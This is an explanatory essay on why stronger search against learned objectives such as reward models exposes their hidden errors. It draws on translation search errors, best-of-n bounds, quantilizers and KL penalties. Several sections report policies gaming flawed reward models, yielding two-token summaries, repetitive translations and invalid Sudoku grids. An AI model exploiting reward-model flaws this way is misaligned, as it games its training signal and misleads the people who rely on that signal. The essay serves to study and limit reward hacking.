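# Why stronger optimisers expose more error in learned objectives

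## What are model error and optimiser error?

Many machine-learning systems work in two stages. Engineers first train a model to score, for example, how helpful a chatbot's answer is, how likely a picture is to show a dog, or how well a German sentence translates an English one. They then search for something with a high score. Either stage can fail, and Ng (2022) spends three chapters of *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for practising engineers, on a test for identifying which stage failed.

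The true objective, written R, is the score that people would want the system to maximise. Nobody can write down R for a task such as "give a helpful answer", so engineers train a learned objective, written R̂, to approximate it from examples. An optimiser is any procedure that looks for inputs with a high learned score, or that trains another model to produce them. An input is whatever R̂ scores, such as an image, a translation, or a prompt together with a response. Machine learning also uses "optimiser" for the algorithm that fits a model's weights to data, but here it means the procedure applied to R̂ after R̂ has been trained.

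### How a model learns a score

A reward model is a learned objective that scores a language model's responses. Its training data usually come from comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The label records only that choice. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses may be wrong.

To turn choices into a score, engineers take an existing language model and add a small layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and outputs a single number. They then assume a rule from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂:

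P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R̂(x, y₁) − R̂(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P over the pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, for example, started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and went through the preference pairs only once because longer training gave no better results.

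The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and we must put true and learned scores on a common scale before subtracting the true score from the learned one.

The way a reward model learns also doesn't match its purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that preference learning typically uses a learned score to compare things, whereas a reward model's score is used to train an agent, and warns that this discrepancy may lead to worse behaviour. The standard test also covers only comparisons. Engineers hold back some of the labelled pairs and report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score.

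An image classifier gets its score differently. Engineers train it on labelled pictures to output a number for each category, and people normally use it to find the category with the highest number for a given picture. But one can also fix the category "dog" and vary the picture. The dog output is then a learned objective, and R is roughly how much the picture looks like a dog to a person. However, the network was trained to separate dogs from other things in photographs, not to rank every possible array of pixels by how doglike it is.

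### Four kinds of optimiser

Best-of-n is the simplest optimiser. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. As Lambert stresses, this does not change the language model, so all the optimisation happens in choosing among the responses. The distribution the responses are drawn from, which here is the language model's own output, is called the base distribution.

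Policy optimisation changes the language model that generates the responses, which is called the policy. During training, the policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the responses. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with above-average scores more probable and the rest less so. This repeats with the updated policy, often for thousands of batches or more. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains another model to predict the expected score, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt. Engineers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty is large when the policy favours text that the starting model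 would rarely write.

In gradient-based input optimisation, every network stays fixed and the input changes. Starting from a photograph or random noise, a program computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the score, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an image that was made by maximising an early classifier's dog score but does not show a dog.

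Exact search guarantees the highest learned score, but trying every candidate is infeasible in most domains. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, a study of neural machine translation, that a vocabulary of 32,000 allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe. Their learned objective was the log-probability that a translation model gives to a sentence. This allows a shortcut, because every further word adds a negative number, so the score of a partial translation can only fall as the translation grows.

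Stahlberg and Byrne first ran beam search, a standard approximate method that builds translations word by word and keeps only the best few partial ones at each step. They used the score of the resulting translation as a threshold. They then searched the tree of possible translations branch by branch, dropping a branch as soon as its score fell below the threshold and raising the threshold whenever they found a better complete translation. This was safe because adding words could only lower a translation's score. Once no branches remained, the best translation they had found was the highest-scoring one possible. The same pruning doesn't work with a reward model, because its score can rise or fall with each added word, and exact search is infeasible for most learned objectives of practical interest.

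### Search strength and reach

These optimisers differ in both search strength and reach, so a single ranking from weak to strong would conflate the two. Search strength is how close an optimiser comes to the highest learned score among the inputs it can produce. Reach is the set of inputs it can produce.

Best-of-1,000 sampling is stronger than best-of-4 from the same chatbot, but both return only text that the chatbot might plausibly write. A language model assigns some probability to almost any string of tokens, so reach here means what a feasible number of draws could turn up. Gradient search over pixels has wide reach but modest strength, because it can find patterns that no camera produces but may still get stuck on a mediocre local peak. By contrast, in one experiment Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations longer than a quarter of the source sentence, which reduced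 its reach but left its strength perfect.

Policy optimisation is hard to classify because training changes which responses the policy is likely to produce. After enough updates, the policy may readily write responses that the starting model would not have produced in a million draws. A KL penalty slows this change by penalising text that the starting model was unlikely to produce, but it doesn't rule any of that text out.

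Experiments often vary an optimiser's strength and reach at the same time. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran best-of-n and PPO against the same reward models, with PPO's KL penalty set to zero. They call best-of-n the more "localized" algorithm and PPO the more aggressive one. A difference between their results could come from strength, reach or both.

### One bad route, two possible causes

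Suppose a navigation app has learned from past trips to predict how long any route will take, and it searches the road network for the route with the shortest predicted time. One morning it sends a driver along the main road, and the trip takes 50 minutes, exactly as predicted. A neighbour makes the same journey by a back road in 35 minutes.

The driver can find out what went wrong by entering the back road by hand and reading the app's prediction for it. If the prediction is 35 minutes, the model was right about the back road and the search missed it. If the prediction is 60 minutes, the search correctly picked the road with the better learned score, and the model was wrong about the back road by 25 minutes. The driver loses 15 minutes in both cases, but a more thorough search would fix only the first error. The second calls for better data on back roads.

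Optimiser error, or search error, is the gap between the highest possible learned score and the learned score the optimiser attains. In the missed-road example it is 15 minutes, assuming no other route has a shorter predicted time. Model error is the difference between the learned and true scores, either at one input (the 25 minutes on the back road) or averaged over a stated distribution, such as all the trips drivers took last month. Regret is the true score lost by optimising R̂ instead of R, and it is 15 minutes in the example where the wrong prediction caused the loss.

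Ng recommends the driver's check under the name Optimization Verification test. An engineer finds a better output than the one the system gave and compares their learned scores. If the better output scores higher, the search algorithm is at fault; otherwise, the scoring function is. Ng divides fixes for a poor classifier the same way in his Stanford lecture slides. Running gradient descent for longer fixes the optimisation algorithm, while switching to a different type of classifier fixes the objective.

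Translation researchers have long made the same distinction. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a search error as a failure to find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as the model giving a higher probability to a worse translation. Some researchers count the sentences on which search fails to find the best score. *Benchmarking Approximate Inference Methods for Neural Structured Prediction* (2019) instead measures how far the score falls below the exact best, for gradient descent and other methods. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017) explains that the distinction helps researchers decide what to improve, since the search algorithm is the more promising target when search errors are common and the model is when they are rare.

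For reward models, it is harder to tell which error caused a bad result. The obvious check is to train a policy on the reward model and see how it behaves, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) object in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a bad policy has two possible explanations. The learned reward may fail to reflect what users want, or the training may have failed to optimise that reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) and *STARC* (2023) raise the same objection, and *STARC* adds that the check takes a lot of compute. All three papers propose ways to compare reward functions directly, without training a policy. An engineer could then establish once how good a reward model is and choose an optimiser later.

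Nobody can measure the true score of a chatbot's answer the way the neighbour can time a drive. Experimenters often use a "gold" model instead, a second scoring model that stands in for the true reward R. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data in which they had flipped different shares of the labels, then used each in turn as the gold model for the others. This method measures error relative to the gold model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the models under test. Lambert lists several sources of error, including a reward model that cannot fit people's preferences, one that overfits its data, and a policy that was badly optimised in training. He says it is an open research question which of these cause the failures that engineers see.

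### The claim in its strong and weak forms

If the navigation app's old search was missing good roads, a much better search ought to help. But a search that covers every track in the county may also find a farm lane that the old search never reached. The app predicts 20 minutes for the lane, because no driver in its data has ever taken it, but the drive actually takes 90. The model has not changed, yet the error at the selected input (learned score minus true score at whatever the optimiser returns) has risen from zero on the main road to 70 minutes on the lane. Real systems can behave like this. When Stahlberg and Byrne replaced beam search with exact search, the best-scoring translation was empty for more than half the sentences.

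The app's model is wrong by perhaps a minute or two on average over last month's trips, but by over an hour on the routes that the new search picks. The farm lane is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the inputs on which engineers trained and tested the model, and that average doesn't include it.

The strong form of the claim is that a reward model's error is undefined until someone specifies an optimiser, just as the distance to a town is undefined without a starting point. The weak form is that the error that matters depends on the optimiser. On this view, each input has a learned score and a true score whether or not anyone searches, so the average error over a stated set of inputs is well defined. That average may still be the wrong number for predicting what will happen, because the optimiser determines which inputs affect the result.

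One objection to the strong form is that the app was wrong about the farm lane by the same 70 minutes before any search found it. A defender can reply that nobody can use a list of errors at every conceivable input, that any single figure requires choosing which inputs to average over, and that only the optimiser's choice of inputs affects results. This is a serious reply, but it moves the defender towards the weak form, because the defender now accepts that the errors exist and is arguing about how to weight them.

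If the strong form is right, accuracy on a fixed test set does not measure a property of the reward model alone, and a finding from Ng's test that the model is at fault applies only to the search that was used. If the weak form is right, the benchmark and Ng's test both remain valid, but a low average error does not guarantee a good outcome. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) defends a claim close to the weak form, that a reward model can have low error on its data distribution and still yield a policy with large regret, mainly because optimising the policy shifts the distribution.

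A quantity computable from R and R̂ alone that bounded the damage under every optimiser would be evidence against the strong form. Evidence against the weak form would be that reward models rank the same from best to worst, with similar losses, whichever optimiser is used. Both forms need to be tested against results from image classifiers, reward models, machine translation and design problems.

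## Why can the two errors not simply be subtracted?

An engineer can measure how much true score a system loses and how much learned score its search fails to gain. A well-known formula in learning theory splits a loss into parts that add up, and the same algebra applies to searching a learned objective. Subtracting the second measurement from the first therefore gives the reward model's part of the loss, but that part changes whenever the optimiser does, so it doesn't measure the reward model alone.

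### The standard split of a trained model's loss

Training a model is itself a search. An algorithm looks through a family of candidate models for one with a low loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. People care about the expected loss over all the data the model might meet. Nobody can compute that, so the algorithm lowers the average loss on the training examples instead. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, take the gap in expected loss between the trained model and the best possible predictor, and split it into three parts:

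- Approximation error is the gap between the best model in the family and the best predictor of any kind.
- Estimation error is the extra loss from choosing the model that does best on the training examples instead of the one that does best on all data.
- Optimisation error is the extra loss from stopping the algorithm before it reaches the lowest training loss.

A larger family of functions lowers approximation error and raises estimation error. More data lowers estimation error but takes longer to process. Bottou and Bousquet find that when computing time is the limit, a crude optimiser can generalise better than a more precise one. Of the four gradient methods they analyse, the two that update the weights after each random example are the worst at minimising the training loss, yet they generalise best because each step takes little computation, which leaves time to process more examples.

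All three parts, including the optimisation error, refer to expected loss. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) marks the optimisation error as never negative, but the definition doesn't ensure this. A model that stopped training early can do better on new data than one that fitted its training examples as closely as possible, and the optimisation error is then negative. The error must be zero or more only if we measure it on the training loss, which the algorithm minimises.

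### Four terms for a search

To split the regret of a search in the same way, fix one set of inputs for all the optimisers under comparison. Let x° be the input with the highest true score, x̂ the input with the highest learned score, and x_A the input that optimiser A returns. Adding and subtracting learned scores gives:

R(x°) − R(x_A) = [R(x°) − R̂(x°)] + [R̂(x°) − R̂(x̂)] + [R̂(x̂) − R̂(x_A)] + [R̂(x_A) − R(x_A)]

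Each learned score is added once and subtracted once, so the learned scores cancel and the equation holds for any R, R̂ and A. In the navigation app example, a route's score is minus its travel time. The app's only wrong prediction is for the farm lane, x̂, which it predicts will take 20 minutes but actually takes 90. The back road, x°, takes 35 minutes and the main road takes 50.

| Term | Old search returns main road | New search returns farm lane |
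|---|---|---|
| Underestimate at the true best, R(x°) − R̂(x°) | 0 | 0 |
| Learned score of the true best minus the highest learned score, R̂(x°) − R̂(x̂) | −15 | −15 |
| Optimiser error, R̂(x̂) − R̂(x_A) | 30 | 0 |
| Error at the selected input, R̂(x_A) − R(x_A) | 0 | 70 |
| Regret | 15 | 55 |

Both errors depend on the learned score of the returned route, R̂(x_A), which is subtracted in the optimiser error and added in the error at the selected input. If a better search raises this score by 30 minutes, the optimiser error falls by 30, and the error at the selected input rises by 30 minus the change in the true score. In the driving example, the drive became 40 minutes longer, so the true score fell by 40 and the error at the selected input rose by 70.

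Subtraction therefore gives the engineer a meaningless figure for the model's error. Under the old search, regret minus optimiser error is 15 − 30 = −15 minutes, which would mean the model's mistakes had saved time. Under the new search it is 55 minutes, even though nobody retrained the model. The result of Ng's test changes too. With the back road as the comparison, the test points to the search as the source of error in the first case and the model in the second.

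Bottou and Bousquet use the same chain of four differences in a proof, with candidate models in place of inputs, expected loss in place of the true score, and training loss in place of the learned one. The chain causes no trouble there because, for the restricted family of models they study, a standard result limits the family's largest gap between training and expected loss to a constant times √(d/m), on average over random training sets. Here d is the number of adjustable weights and m is the number of training examples. The limit covers whichever model the algorithm returns, so a better optimiser can only improve the guarantee.

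A similar limit would bound regret for reward models. If the learned score were never wrong by more than ε on any input, the two terms that compare R with R̂ could add at most 2ε. The term that equals −15 in the table can never be positive, so regret could not exceed 2ε plus the optimiser error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a regret bound for best-of-n that also grows with the reward model's largest error. But no test set can establish the largest error over all inputs.

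### A learned objective with rare flaws

The average error can be tiny even when the learned score is badly wrong on some inputs. Suppose that 99.99% of inputs are ordinary, with learned and true scores that agree exactly and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining 0.01% are flaws, with a learned score of 2 and a true score of 0. The average error under random sampling is then 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002. Accuracy on the usual pairwise test is also high, at about 99.98%, because the learned score is higher for the worse input only when a pair contains one flaw and one ordinary input.

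Best-of-n returns a flawed input whenever the n draws include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the best of n ordinary inputs, which scores n/(n + 1) on average. The expected true score is therefore 0.9999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

| Draws (n) | Chance of returning a flaw | Expected true score | Expected optimiser error | Expected error at the selected input | n × average error |
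|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | near 0 | near 0 | 2.00 | 20 |

The average error is 0.0002 in every row because the learned objective never changes. The optimiser error falls with each row. An engineer who watched only the learned score would see it rise from 0.50 to 2.00 and miss that the true score peaks at around 100 draws. At that point, one more draw improves the best ordinary input by about 1/n², or 0.0001, and raises the risk of hitting a flaw by about the same amount. If flaws were a hundred times rarer, the peak would come at around 1,000 draws.

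Suppose a second learned objective has the same average error but none of the first one's flaws. It is wrong by 0.0002 on every input, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Best-of-100,000 then returns an input whose true value is within 0.0004 of the best it drew. Average error does not distinguish the two objectives. The choice between them hardly matters with two draws, but it determines almost the whole result with 100,000.

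### How far test error limits the damage

Test error is still informative about weak search. Let π(x) be the probability that a single draw from the base distribution is x, and let q(x) be the probability that best-of-n returns x. Best-of-n can return x only if x turns up among the n draws. Each draw is x with probability π(x), so the chance that at least one of them is x cannot exceed n × π(x). Hence q(x) ≤ n × π(x) for every input. Multiplying both sides by the absolute error at x and summing over all inputs gives:

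Σ q(x) |R̂(x) − R(x)| ≤ n × Σ π(x) |R̂(x) − R(x)|

The left side is the expected absolute error at the selected input, and the right side is n times the average error on test inputs drawn from the same base distribution. The proof works for any optimiser whose density ratio, q(x)/π(x), has a known upper bound.

The last two columns of the table show that this bound is nearly exact up to 1,000 draws in the flaw example. A flawed input is always selected over sound ones there, so each extra draw raises the risk of selecting a flaw by almost the full chance that the draw is flawed. At 10,000 draws the bound reaches 2, the largest error any input has, and from then on it is no longer useful.

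*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of best-of-n using the mean squared error under the base model instead. The bound has two terms. The first falls roughly as 1/n, because more draws make it more likely that a good response is among the candidates. The second grows as the square root of the product of n and the mean squared error, because more draws also reach rare responses where the reward model is less reliable. For small, common errors, the second term grows much more slowly than n times the average absolute error. For the rare, large flaws in the table it is looser, giving 0.2 at 100 draws where the simple bound gives 0.02.

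Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n loses about as much as the bound allows, up to logarithmic factors, so a tighter proof could not remove the growth with n. These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may do far better. Huang and colleagues also note that an engineer may be unable to tell how many draws it takes for the losses to begin, especially for each prompt separately.

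These results count against the strong form of the claim, that a reward model has no definite error until someone names an optimiser. The average error comes from test data and the factor n from the engineer's choice of search, so an engineer can find each without the other. Multiplying them gives only an upper limit on the damage, which applies to every reward model with that average error. The weak form of the claim still holds, because for the same average error the limit is a hundred times higher at 1,000 draws than at 10.

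Policy optimisation has a counterpart to this product. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of training with a KL penalty in terms of the learned objective's error on the inputs with true labels and a coverage factor. The coverage factor measures how well those inputs represent the policies that lie between the one optimal for the learned objective and the one optimal for the true objective. If scores are bounded, the error is too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large.

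Exact search is the extreme case. It always returns x̂, so its density ratio at x̂ is 1/π(x̂). There are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so the least probable of them must have a base probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ or less. If x̂ is such a string, the bound permits an error 10⁹⁰ times the average. If the base distribution never produces x̂, or if inputs vary continuously so that each has probability zero, the bound has no finite factor.

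### Capping the optimiser

If the density ratio links test error to damage, an engineer could build an optimiser that keeps the ratio below a fixed limit. Jessica Taylor proposed such a design, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, gives the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

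A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by learned score and picks at random from the top fraction q. This multiplies an action's base probability by at most 1/q. If actions do some hidden harm that the learned score omits, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* explains two further results of Taylor's. First, no other strategy that departs as far from the base distribution can guarantee a lower limit on hidden harm, since an adversary could put all the harm on the action whose probability the strategy raises by the largest factor. Second, for a given limit on that factor, quantilizing attains the highest learned score.

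In the flaw example, best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer have the same ceiling of 100. Flaws make up a hundredth of the top 1% of inputs, so the quantilizer returns a flaw 1% of the time. Its expected true score is about 0.985, against 0.980 for best-of-100. At a ceiling of 10,000, best-of-n does better. A 0.0001-quantilizer picks only from the top 0.01% of inputs, all of which are flaws, whereas best-of-10,000 avoids them more than a third of the time. The right ceiling depends on how common the flaws are, which the engineer may not know.

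The guarantee also depends on what values the hidden costs can take. *When to use quantilization* points out that if every action's hidden cost is below a modest limit, picking the top action has a guarantee too. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee, and only sampling from the base distribution is safe. Large gains on some actions can offset large losses on others in the average, but selection may then keep the losses and discard the gains. The bound for best-of-n uses absolute errors for the same reason.

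A KL penalty restrains the optimiser less firmly. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(R̂/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the inputs in the flaw example are treated as responses to a single prompt, the ideal policy at β = 0.2 puts 7% of its probability on flaws and has an expected true score of 0.75. Halving β to 0.1 raises the probability of flaws to 96% and cuts the expected true score to 0.04.

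Huang and colleagues limit optimisation more firmly with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws n responses, computes a threshold from their learned scores, and accepts new draws with a probability proportional to how far their scores exceed that threshold. A separate setting limits how strongly the algorithm can favour high scores, so extra draws make the sampling more accurate without shifting it further towards rare responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. The algorithm's regret guarantee also holds for every sufficiently large n, but an engineer still has to choose the setting well without knowing the reward model's true error.

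### Overestimates from unbiased errors

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even a learned objective that is right on average tends to overestimate the option it scores highest. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each is estimated with independent, normally distributed noise of mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. Whoever picks that option should therefore expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about twice the standard deviation, according to Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

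The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, because true value then has more influence on which option is chosen. It weakens more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart. At two standard deviations it is 0.21, even though the chooser then picks the best option 92% of the time.

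In the flaw example, subtracting 0.0002 from every learned score makes the scores unbiased, with an average error of exactly zero. But the subtraction doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n returns the same inputs as before, and best-of-100,000 still almost always returns a flaw.

Disappointment can be positive even when regret is zero. When all three options are worth zero, choosing any of them loses nothing, although the error at the selected input averages 0.85. In the four-term split, negative terms cancel this error. A growing overestimate therefore does not prove that stronger search is doing harm, and with Gaussian errors the true score can keep rising as the overestimate grows.

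Muehlhauser proposes modelling the uncertainty in the estimates and using Bayesian methods, which pull extreme estimates back towards what one expected beforehand. This is a legitimate way to subtract error when the chooser knows how large the errors tend to be, as with measurement noise of a known size. In the flaw example, the engineer would have to know that a learned score of 2 goes with a true score of 0, but a test on 1,000 random inputs would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including even one such case.

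## Why do the flaws lie where test data do not reach?

Training removes a learned objective's errors only where they raise the training loss. If a reward model misjudges a common kind of response, the loss goes up and the algorithm adjusts the weights, but an error on responses that never occur in the data doesn't affect the loss, so it remains. Held-out test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so the test misses that error too.

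### Many functions fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first implies that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second implies under 5%. In the paper's simulations, the predicted peak depended on the fitting algorithm's starting value for D, and some predictions were orders of magnitude apart.

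A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other data. To detect this, researchers retrain a model several times and change only an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance features of training. In one study, they built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants usually occur together, so each model used a different selection, with one variant from each such group. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the models' performance on the two populations was only 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

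Biased data cause a different kind of failure from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would tend to learn the same shortcut, whereas underspecification gives each training run its own errors, which comparing two runs can expose.

An optimiser can target errors of this second kind. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which some weights are random and never trained. Two versions with different random weights have the same test error, but adding a small, carefully chosen shift to every test input can roughly triple the error of one while barely changing the error of the other.

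### Reward models that differ only in their seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of comparison on reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times with different seeds, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same task data, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes. On held-out comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

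Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model to pick the best of n summaries and scored the winner with the others. These are the averages for the largest models:

| Draws (n) | Score from the model that picked | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | How often two models with different pretraining pick the same summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
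| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 26% |

The gap between the score from the model that picks the winner and the score from differently pretrained models grows from zero to 0.53. Checking the winner only with models from the same pretraining run would miss about half of that gap. Larger models did not close the gap. At 64 draws, it was 0.28 for the smallest size and 0.56 for the middle one.

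All three scores rise with n, so the table shows a growing overestimate but no harm from search. The optimizer's curse, described by Smith and Winkler, would produce some of this overestimate even if the models disagreed equally about every summary. The policy optimisation results bear more directly on unfamiliar inputs. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five new summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining. We would expect this if the policy was moving into regions that the preference data did not cover. However, agreement would also fall if the policy's five summaries became nearly equal in quality, so unfamiliar inputs may not explain the whole decline.

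Reward models with similar accuracy also led to very different policies. On a dialogue task, the smallest reward models averaged 66.7% accuracy and the largest 69.2%. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on single reward models of each size and scored the results with a bigger reward model. Under the strongest KL penalty, policies trained on the smallest reward models scored 0.64 and those trained on the largest scored 0.76. With a penalty a twelfth as large, the scores were −0.35 and 2.32. These reward models differ in size as well as seed. The bigger model was also trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of their errors. For the policies trained on the largest reward models, ratings from a separate language model, PaLM 2, showed more damage from optimisation than the bigger reward model's scores did.

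Disagreement between reward models trained from different seeds reveals some flaws but misses the errors the models share. Averaging the models has a similar limit. It helped when five models with different pretraining were averaged: with 64 draws, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single model. But some shared errors remained. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After policy optimisation, roughly half of responses contained them under three of the five reward models, and also under the average of all five. The labels had shown no preference for lists, so the models must have generalised in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this can happen far from the training data, where every member of an ensemble may extrapolate alike.

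Later work has looked for causes that all such models share. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) test reward models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with responses from familiar and unfamiliar language models. They trace poor generalisation to the Bradley–Terry loss, which can always be reduced by widening the gap between two scores. This spreads out the lengths of the internal vectors from which the reward model computes its scores, and long vectors can produce extreme scores. Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. They report better accuracy in all four combinations. A policy trained on one of their improved reward models wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark.

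If Hong and colleagues are right about the cause, part of the error outside the data comes from the loss and will recur with every random seed. However, the unfamiliar responses they tested came from ordinary language models, which is a milder test than text an optimiser has selected for its score. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes merging several expert networks into one reward model, also warns that methods for strengthening a single reward model can leave systematic biases in place.

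### When the policy leaves the training data

In a covariate shift, the inputs change between training and use while the correct score for each input stays the same. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) created one in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* using Sudoku grids, for which a program can check the true objective exactly. They trained a reward model on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids to recognise valid ones. Every training grid ended in 1, so the data contained no information about grids with other endings.

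The reward model was 96.5% accurate on test grids, which also ended in 1. Pang and colleagues found that it accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. They then trained a policy to complete partly filled grids, using the reward model's estimated probability that a grid was valid as the reward. The average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the completed grids were valid.

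The test accuracy was a poor guide here for a second reason. The reward model accepted only one in a thousand invalid grids with the familiar ending, so nearly all of its test errors must have been rejections of valid grids. Such errors can make an optimiser overlook a good grid but not choose a bad one. The policy was misled by invalid grids that the reward model accepted, and the test contained almost no errors of that kind.

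The same thing happened with ordinary text. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser to maximise the score of a classifier that was 79% accurate at judging whether a summary was faithful to an article. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After policy optimisation, over 90% of the summaries had two tokens or fewer. They also trained a translation system on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, with repeats making up over 40% of their three-token sequences. For long source sentences, BLEURT gave such translations an average score of 42.7, slightly above the 42.3 it gave to translations with little repetition. The system's long translations became more repetitive as training continued.

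A flaw can also come from inside the training data and escape testing if it is rare enough. In another Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues labelled 500 invalid grids as valid in a set of a million examples. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. Only one test example in 2,000 would be expected to contain the pattern, so it hardly affected the reward model's accuracy on test data, which was 99.3%. Yet the model accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 that it was given. About 85% of the policy's grids then ended in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid.

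### Why random tests miss nearby errors

Testing more inputs may not reveal a network's errors, even when the errors lie very close to the inputs tested. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues then moved points along the spheres in the direction that most increased the network's loss, and found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

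A simpler network that Gilmer and colleagues tested shows how testing so many random points can miss such errors. After a rotation of the axes, the network squares each of a point's 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If the total is below 1, it assigns the point to the inner sphere. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. When they trained this network on a million points, more than half of the coefficients fell outside that range, but they again found no errors in 20 million random points.

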